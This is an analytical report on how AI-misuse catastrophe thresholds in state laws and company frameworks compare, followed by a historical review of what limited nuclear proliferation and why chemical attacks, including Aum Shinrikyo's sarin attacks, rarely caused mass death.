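California and New York require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but crossing the threshold doesn't make a model illegal. Developers decide for themselves which capabilities could pose such a risk. Some reporting duties begin at a much lower level of harm. If someone steals a frontier model's parameters and one person is injured as a result, the developer must tell the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

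AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It gives no such instruction for the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the threshold of 50.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have used much higher figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm at "severe scale" but gives no number.

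If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's casualty figure is about 40 times the one in California law. Its money figure is at least 200 times as high. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model poses no significant risk of severe harm under its own definition, even if the same model poses a catastrophic risk under state law.

The difference matters less in practice than these ratios suggest, because companies tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model that helped with the poison attack might get that rating, even though a dozen deaths are far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A developer can also test for such a capability before release, when there is no death toll to measure.

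State law may also lead the companies to lower their thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk," as the statute defines it. A developer that looked only for capabilities likely to kill thousands would miss a range of attacks that the law covers.

### The three attacks compared

The table assumes that a frontier model materially contributed to each attack with help that was not publicly available elsewhere. The 1948 definition and the American criminal statute apply to weapons whether or not anyone used AI.

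| Definition | Poison attack | Cyberattack | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1948 | Yes | No | Arguable |
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | Yes | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Unclear, because "mass casualties" has no number | Yes, if it hits critical infrastructure | Probably |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, with more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight |
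| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with 50 or more dead or seriously injured | Yes, if the model helped with a cyber weapon | Yes, if the model helped with a cyber weapon |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Probably not | No | No, unless the economic damage is enormous |
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | No | No, unless the economic damage is enormous |

The blackout kills more people than the other two attacks combined, but it fits the older definitions less well than the poisoning does. Those definitions depend on the weapon used, and the hackers use none of the listed weapons.

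Whether the poison attack meets a threshold depends largely on how many of the injuries count as "serious". Many people who go to hospital after a chemical attack have mild symptoms or none and go home the same day, so even thousands of injuries may not meet the thresholds in the state laws. If only 30 people had serious injuries, the 12 deaths would bring the total to 42, which is below California's threshold. Meeting OpenAI's threshold would take thousands of grave injuries.

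Some of the two billion dollars might also not count toward the threshold. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act count damage to, or loss of, property, which they define as "tangible or intangible" and which could therefore include data. Earlier drafts in both states referred instead to damage to "rights in money or property". Most of the cost of a large cyberattack may be sales that companies lose while their systems are down, and a developer could argue that lost sales are not lost property. If $1.2 billion of the total were lost sales and a court accepted that argument, the remaining $800 million would fall below the threshold.

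Indirect deaths from a cyberattack are hard to prove because death certificates are unlikely to list the attack as the cause. Researchers usually compare the number of people who died during a blackout with the number expected to die anyway, which gives an estimate with a margin of error. If they estimate 300 excess deaths, with a plausible range of 40 to 560, the central figure is six times California's threshold of 50, but the low end is below it. The state would also have to show that the model materially contributed to those deaths, rather than, for instance, a utility that had neglected its backup equipment.

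### Deaths, injuries and money

Deaths are the best measure for comparing AI misuse with nuclear and chemical weapons, because a death counts the same in 1945 and 2026, and in rich and poor countries. Injuries range from a day of nausea to permanent paralysis, and hospitals record them differently. Financial loss is an even worse measure, because the same outage costs more where wages and property prices are high, and a fixed dollar threshold falls in real terms as prices rise. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its value in ten years.

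A threshold that counts financial losses can also put a nerve agent attack and an expensive computer failure in the same category. Evidence that AI makes expensive computer failures more likely then becomes evidence of "catastrophic risk", and somebody could use it, without anyone noticing the mismatch, to support measures designed to prevent mass death.

But a count of deaths alone leaves out a lot. Whether a poisoned person survives depends partly on the nearest hospital, so two identical attacks can have very different death tolls. An attack that leaves thousands of people with lasting lung or nerve damage is a disaster even if only a dozen die. It may also have come close to killing many more, and a regulator who ignored it would learn nothing from the near miss. Financial losses are a practical measure because companies and insurers can estimate them within days, while estimates of indirect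 deaths may take months. Large losses can also lead to deaths, for example when a hospital group can't afford to reopen a ward.

The right measure therefore depends on its purpose. California and New York mostly use theirs to decide which risks a developer must assess and report. A false alarm creates some extra work and paperwork, so a low threshold that counts injuries and monetary damage is sensible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, guesses that the bill's drafters set the thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with" and welcomes them. But the bill also uses catastrophic risk as a trigger for emergency powers. The case for a low threshold is weaker there, because using those powers by mistake could do considerable harm.

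A threshold of 1,000 deaths from one attack, including indirect deaths, is more suitable for judging the claim that AI misuse threatens mass death. Very few terrorist attacks have killed that many people, and the figure is close to the lower end of the companies' "thousands". The exact number is arbitrary, and the blackout might qualify at 500 but not at 1,000, so it is better to give the estimated toll along with any verdict. Evidence that AI could enable the blackout or the poison attack would still be alarming and could establish a catastrophic risk under Californian law, but it would not establish a risk of mass death unless the same methods could plausibly kill many more people.

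## Nuclear weapons: what kept the number of owners small

The only two nuclear attacks each killed tens of thousands of people, so nuclear weapons easily pass a threshold of 1,000 deaths. It is less obvious why so few states own them. In the early 1960s, well-informed people expected the weapons to spread quickly. The reasons they were wrong matter to anyone who expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread the same way.

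### What the forecasters expected

The best-known forecast is President John F. Kennedy's. In March 1963, a reporter asked him whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests, according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (1963). Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. The condition referred to the test ban talks, and people who cite the warning tend to leave it out.

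In *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, Lavoy (2004) traces the forecast to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. He also estimated, for most of the countries he considered, how soon each could test a bomb and how much it wanted one.

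| State on McNamara's list | Years to a first test, as of 1963 | Motivation, in his view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built a bomb in secret in 1967 |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but dependent on China | Tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | No estimate | No estimate | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Considered a bomb, never built one |
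| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but dependent on China | Never built one |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | Considered a bomb, never built one |

Half the states on the list eventually built a bomb, but only China and Israel did so by 1973. McNamara left out Pakistan and North Korea, which both now have nuclear weapons. Kennedy's totals were further off. There were six nuclear-armed states in 1970, and seven in 1975 if one counts India, which called its test a peaceful explosion.

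Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A few owners can still hold many weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had some 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended.

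Four other states have had nuclear weapons on their territory and given them up. South Africa ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled its bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and gave them up in exchange for economic and security assistance. Argentina and Brazil dropped their weapons programmes, and Egypt stopped seeking a bomb after losing the 1967 war with Israel. Iraq, Syria and Libya also ended up without nuclear weapons, though under much more pressure.

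McNamara's estimates of countries' motivation proved more useful than his estimates of their ability. He thought eight countries could test a bomb within about six years: the six with a figure in the table, plus Canada and Italy. He rated only China's and Israel's motivation above "moderate", and both built the bomb. Of the other six, only India did. He estimated that Canada was one or two years from a test, closer than Israel, but Canada never conducted one.

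In a US government memorandum, *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) treated the decision to build a bomb as a political and military calculation that differed from country to country, and argued that American policy should address the particular factors in each. This was a better account than the assumption, held by many people at the time, that any country able to build nuclear weapons would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to, in a passage quoted in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk. Healey was generalising from very few cases, since only three countries had the weapons when he wrote.

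### Material and knowledge

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in usable amounts. A state has to enrich uranium in a special plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel in another plant. These facilities are expensive, take years to build and need equipment that few companies make, so other governments have several chances to notice them.

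Knowledge spread much more easily. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret project to find out how far a country could get toward a bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible weapon from open publications alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the next year. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not reveal whether they were on the right track.

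The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The physicists put their finished design through a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Three physicists completed the design on paper. Nobody built the device, and they never had to obtain fissile material, which an appendix to their report identified as the major expense. The appendix put the cost of the necessary plants at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them, including the wages of several hundred people.

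Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. A design on paper also leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working alongside others who have done the job before. Still, the experiment suggests that material was a greater barrier than knowledge. An adviser, human or AI, who could help only with the design would leave the most expensive part of the work undone.

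Large plants are detectable in principle, but governments have often failed to detect them or have misjudged what they saw. In 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. In 1964 new satellite pictures showed that China's weapons programme was much more ambitious than the CIA had believed. Herzog and a co-author expect AI to make it easier to hide a weapons programme. In their model, AI speeds up the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, while detection improves in occasional steps, so inspectors may fall behind at times.

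### The Baruch Plan

Because the bomb depended on scarce material, some American officials hoped to give that material a single owner. In March 1946, a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first bombs, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the authority would have had a worldwide monopoly on the facilities, materials and processes needed for atomic weapons. The proposal relied more on having the authority do the dangerous work instead of states than on inspecting them.

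Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate at the United Nations, adopted most of this and added penalties. A state that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban the weapons first and discuss later how to check compliance. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further.

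Different wording on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because neither the Soviet Union nor the United States wanted an agreement enough to risk being the one without the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, dates his crash programme to build a bomb to August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The United States wouldn't surrender its bombs without adequate controls while it feared the Soviet army in Europe.

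The most ambitious control proposed never took effect, but the number of nuclear-armed states stayed small anyway. Later controls let states keep their own reactors and enrichment plants and tried to limit what they did with them.

### The treaty and its inspectors

The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. Under it, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. In return they got help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

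The treaty was weak at first. The CIA's *Prospects for the Nonproliferation Treaty* counted 83 signatures by late November 1968 but only four of the 43 ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect. France and China declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Membership reached 91 by 1975 and is now 191, which is close to universal, but India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

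Operators of nuclear plants declare what they hold and record what comes in and goes out, and inspectors check those records against their own counts, measurements, seals and cameras. The figures never match exactly in a plant that handles tonnes of powder and liquid, so inspectors need a limit on how much material can be missing before they accuse an operator. If they treated every missing gram as a violation, they would have to accuse every such plant.

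The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their work at a plant so that they can conclude, for each accounting period, that nobody has diverted a significant quantity. They also need to detect any diversion in time, so they visit more often where the material would need less processing for use in a weapon. Whether computer chips could serve as a similar unit for AI is a separate question.

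The IAEA's threshold is partly a political choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its members would have to pay for the extra inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. Moore concludes that a state might be able to divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the amount that triggers an alarm.

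A more serious weakness is that a basic safeguards agreement covers only what a state declares. In the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Joining the protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have done so.

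The bargain is also under strain. SIPRI reports that in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces had expired that February. States without nuclear weapons can reasonably complain that the nuclear-armed states in the treaty aren't keeping their promise to disarm, though none has yet responded by building a bomb.

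### Suppliers and the Khan network

India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed the countries that sold nuclear technology, because India had used ostensibly peaceful facilities to make its device. That year exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Some of them also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set guidelines for sensitive exports. A government that wanted a bomb now had to make more of the equipment itself or buy it in secret, and both took longer and cost more.

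Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, got round these controls. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in enriching uranium, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. From the 1980s he and a ring of middlemen in several countries sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute. The network collapsed after American and British officials intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003. Libya renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

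The Khan network is the main case of nuclear supply outside government control. Khan sold centrifuge technology for well over a decade before anyone stopped him, so Robichaud's view that export controls "held up surprisingly well" against the network seems generous. But all three known customers were states, and even they needed factories, staff and years of work. Only North Korea went on to build bombs, and its first ones probably used plutonium from its own reactor.

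### Allies, sanctions and force

A state that feels safe has less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that had no nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its satellites. McNamara's table has the words "USSR prohibits" for Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany in place of an estimate of how soon they could test. American protection probably did more than any inspection to keep West Germany and Japan from building a bomb, since both had the industry to do so. It did not stop Britain and France, which were also American allies, from building their own.

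Governments have also punished states that kept pursuing nuclear weapons. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. These failed to stop North Korea. The prospect of sanctions may have deterred other states from getting that far, but this is hard to prove. In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear facilities and proposed a joint attack to the Soviet Union, which refused. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The strike on Iraq didn't end its interest in a bomb, since inspectors had to dismantle a covert programme there ten years later.

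Iran is the latest test of whether force can prevent proliferation. In June 2025, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first strikes. Its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

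The IAEA's last estimate of that stockpile was 440.9 kilograms in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If all of it was enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran had reached, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the inspectors knowing less than before.

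### What the weapons have done, and who has never had one

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki fall into two groups, according to the historian Wellerstein (2020) in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* In the 1940s, the US military estimated that about 70,000 people died in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, or 110,000 in all. In the 1970s, Japanese and international scientists estimated about 140,000 and 70,000, or 210,000 in all. They tried to include people whom the earlier counts had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers.

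Most of these estimates cover deaths within several months of the bombing. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two groups of estimates, because they rest on different assumptions about who was in the cities that day. The disagreement hardly matters for judging severity, since even the lowest figure, for Nagasaki, is 40 times the threshold of 1,000.

A state at war carried out both attacks. No non-state group has acquired a nuclear weapon, so the history contains no example of the kind of attacker people usually worry about with AI misuse. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, said after the September 11 attacks that a terrorist group could "certainly" make a nuclear weapon if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources. Few of the restraints that worked on states would do much to stop such a group.

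| Restraint | Effect on states | Where it fell short | Effect on a non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce fissile material | Made every programme slow and expensive | Determined states made their own | Strong, if states guard their stocks |
| NPT | Committed nearly all states to doing without | Some states stayed out or cheated | Almost none |
| IAEA safeguards | Made it risky to divert declared material | Undeclared plants | Indirect, by revealing that material is missing |
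| Supplier controls | Raised the cost of equipment | The Khan network | Some |
| Alliance guarantees | Reduced the wish for a bomb | Britain and France | None |
| Sanctions and force | Delayed some programmes | North Korea, and Iran's missing uranium | Little from sanctions, some from force |

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

One explanation for the gap between Kennedy's warning and today's nine nuclear states is that the danger was never as great as he suggested. Even at the time, American intelligence analysts were less alarmed than he was. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) named only Sweden and India as further non-communist countries that might start a programme in time to have weapons by 1971. According to Lavoy, a June 1963 estimate found that eight countries besides France had the means to build a bomb but that probably only China had started. By January 1966 the analysts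 expected only India to start a new programme in the next several years. That was two years before the NPT opened for signature and eight years before exporters drew up their trigger list, so those controls can't explain why the forecast had shrunk.

The other explanation is that alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons led governments to adopt the controls that limited it. Kennedy's government kept pursuing a test ban and got a partial one in 1963. The CIA considered it a political and psychological deterrent to most states, though not to China, France or Israel. In 1965 the US Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told President Johnson that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. Lavoy thinks Johnson's decision to make nonproliferation a priority slowed it considerably. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear. Nuclear exporters tightened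 their rules, and only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired the bomb after that.

American intelligence analysts reviewed the question in 1985 and found some truth in both explanations. They concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because governments in developing countries had less incentive to seek a bomb than people had once thought. They added that over the previous decade the disadvantages of seeking one had grown and the expected benefits had shrunk.

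The evidence suggests that the alarm of 1963 was exaggerated, at least in its numbers. Kennedy's forecast counted the countries that could build a bomb, but most of them didn't want one badly enough. The controls probably mattered more after 1974, when poorer states with stronger motives and weaker allies could obtain the technology. They didn't stop Pakistan or North Korea, but they made the attempt slow and expensive, and nobody knows how many other governments they deterred.

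In the model of expected deaths, the forecasters of 1963 had a fair idea of N, the number of capable actors, but badly overestimated a, the chance that each would act. Treating everyone with access to a powerful AI model as a potential mass murderer repeats that mistake. But alliances, treaties and the fear of sanctions made governments unlikely to act, and these give a group that already wants to kill thousands of people little reason to stop. Of the barriers that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, the scarcity of fissile material is the main one that would also hinder such a group.

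## Chemical weapons: why wide availability has rarely meant mass death

Chemical weapons need no material as scarce as enriched uranium. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, which probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Companies in most countries make or trade toxic chemicals, and millions of people have studied chemistry, so no government can restrict access to all these materials and skills. In this respect AI is more like chemical weapons than nuclear weapons, because it also comes from a large civilian industry whose products and skills are widely used.

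Very few chemical attacks have killed thousands of people, and states carried out all of them. If access were the main obstacle, there should have been many such attacks.

### The record

On April 22, 1915, German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Estimates of the deaths that day range from under 1,000 to about 5,000. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, or about 1% of all military deaths, and injured more than a million. More than half of the soldiers killed by gas were Russians, whose losses are poorly documented. The armies used well over 100,000 tonnes of gas, more than a tonne for each person killed. Soldiers soon had masks and learned to use them, and after that gas mostly wounded men and slowed them down.

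Civilians without masks have fared much worse. On March 16, 1988, Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons for hours, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people. On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad, whose government denied responsibility. French intelligence counted at least 281 deaths in videos, Britain estimated at least 350, and the United States estimated 1,429. These figures leave it unclear whether the Ghouta attack passed a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

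| Attack | Attacker | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–18 | Armies on both sides | About 90,000 | More than 1 million |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraq | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–10,000 |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syria | 281–1,429 | About 3,600 treated at three hospitals |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syria | About 90 | Several hundred |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 | About 200 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 or 14 | 3,796–6,252, most of them mild |

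The table covers weapons used in war and terrorism, so it leaves out the worst mass killing with a poisonous chemical. At Auschwitz the Nazis murdered some 900,000 people in gas chambers, most of them with a commercial pesticide. The victims were prisoners who could not escape. In 1984 an accidental leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, also killed thousands of people. So the low death tolls of most chemical attacks don't mean the chemicals are too weak to cause mass death.

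Non-state groups have done far less harm with chemical weapons than states have. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. Islamic State controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, including its university laboratories and factories, from 2014 to 2017. It made mustard agent and carried out dozens of chemical attacks, but each killed a handful of people at most.

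*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks in Japan, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no group had killed even 100 people in one attack with such a weapon.

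### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, who ran a yoga school in Tokyo, founded the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. The most detailed account of its weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed cult members, including several on death row, between 2008 and 2012.

The cult had about 4,000 followers at the end of 1989 and perhaps 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with more in Russia. By some estimates, its assets reached a billion dollars. By 1990 its leaders had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who was investigating the cult, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 of his followers stood for parliament. They spent about $7 million on the campaign, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. The defeat hardened his belief that the public was not worth saving.

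The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990 its members grew large volumes of what they hoped was botulinum toxin and sent trucks to spread it at targets including two US naval bases, Tokyo's Narita airport and the parliament building. Nobody died, and the public didn't notice. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. A later attempt with anthrax also failed.

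In 1993 the cult turned to sarin. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, worked mainly from published literature and made a small quantity that summer. Hideo Murai, the cult's head of science, then ordered the production of about 70 tonnes. The cult built a factory, which the United Nations later valued at $30 million, and assigned about 100 members to it. The factory never made any sarin, and every attack used much smaller amounts from the cult's laboratories.

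Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, gave Danzig and colleagues a list of 12 chemical attacks between November 1993 and mid-1995. Most targeted individuals, and most failed. During an attack on the leader of a rival religious group, the cult's truck caught fire. One of the cult's engineers had warned Murai that this would happen. The attackers fled, and one needed an antidote to survive.

On June 27, 1994, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, intending to kill judges who seemed likely to rule against the cult. The judges survived, but a light wind carried the gas to nearby homes, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. The police focused on a local man who kept weedkiller at home and overlooked the cult.

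The cult attacked the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, because it had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings. It chose lines that ran near police headquarters and the hour when officers arrived for work. Members had destroyed most of their sarin that winter, after newspapers reported traces of it near the factory, so they had to make more in about two days. The new batch was impure and about half as potent as the sarin used in Matsumoto. Thirteen people died, and later counts add a victim who died in 2020.

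Estimates of the injured vary more. Prosecutors first counted 3,796, while Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives more than 5,500. Danzig and colleagues use a later figure of 6,252, but explain that it is mainly people who sought compensation and that probably only a few hundred were severely hurt. Some of those still had trouble with memory and coordination more than seven years later. The attack would easily meet California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would take about 70 such attacks to kill 1,000 people.

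### Why so large an effort killed so few

Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a design on paper leaves out. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British scientists trying to build a new type of laser. All those who relied only on published articles failed. The ones who succeeded had spent time with people who already had a working laser, and had picked up things that nobody had thought to write down.

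Danzig and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the cult's two programmes. They compare growing a dangerous microbe to learning a sport or a foreign language. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig saying that this work takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can "follow the recipe". Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes from that programme's failure that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than many people have suggested. That is reasonable, but the cult gave the job to the wrong specialist, so its failure is weak evidence of how a better-staffed group would do.

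A lack of tacit knowledge held back the chemical programme less, at least in the laboratory. Tsuchiya had the right training and got what he needed from the library. The factory required other skills, such as engineering and managing a large project, and Nakagawa blamed its failure on Murai and another leader who lacked them. Nakagawa also believed that the cult would have succeeded within a few years. His opinion deserves some weight because he was there, though he was not an engineer.

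Even a group that has the substance may be far from able to cause mass death. Most of the poison ends up where nobody is breathing it, people run away, and doctors treat many of those who were exposed. People often claim that an amount of poison could kill a city after dividing it by the lethal dose, which assumes that every drop reaches somebody. If, to use invented numbers, a container holds a million lethal doses and one dose in 100,000 reaches a person in full, ten people die. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult consistently had trouble spreading its agents, and they expect other groups to have similar trouble.

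Secrecy also hurt the programme. The cult could not advertise for engineers as a company can, so it gave its most sensitive work to a small circle of trusted leaders, whether or not they were suited to it. Asahara's followers treated his orders as divine, so people who saw that a plan would fail had little power to stop it. Endo kept his programme after repeated failures because he ranked high in the cult, while Tsuchiya, a much better scientist, had almost no influence.

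The Japanese police did less than they should have to stop Aum Shinrikyo, but they still hindered it. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a column noting that the police had evidence of poison gas production but couldn't prosecute because no Japanese law banned it. Even so, fear of a raid led the cult to shut down its chemical work, destroy its best sarin and attack before it was ready. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can disrupt a weapons programme even when it fails to deter one.

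Most terrorists have no reason to go to this trouble. Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that building a weapon takes a bomb-maker days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. In 2004 a group with ordinary explosives killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid, about 14 times as many as died in Tokyo.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The main international control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It has 193 members and, unlike the NPT, allows none of them to keep the weapons. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, an Indian government summary, members must destroy their chemical weapons and may not help any person, group or state get them.

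A ban on the chemicals themselves would have severely damaged industry, so the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Its text, reproduced by the online law library PacLII, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in an army's bomb. The limit on quantities matters because anyone can claim a peaceful purpose. A laboratory might need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could hardly justify a tonne.

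Tear gas shows how the rule works. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argue that it is a toxic chemical and therefore a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Police may use it on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, reported finding tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

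The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which makes it attractive for other dual-use technologies, perhaps including AI. But an inspector can't see an intention. The Convention therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors check:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and little peaceful use, such as sarin. A member may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
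- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are dangerous but have some commercial uses.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

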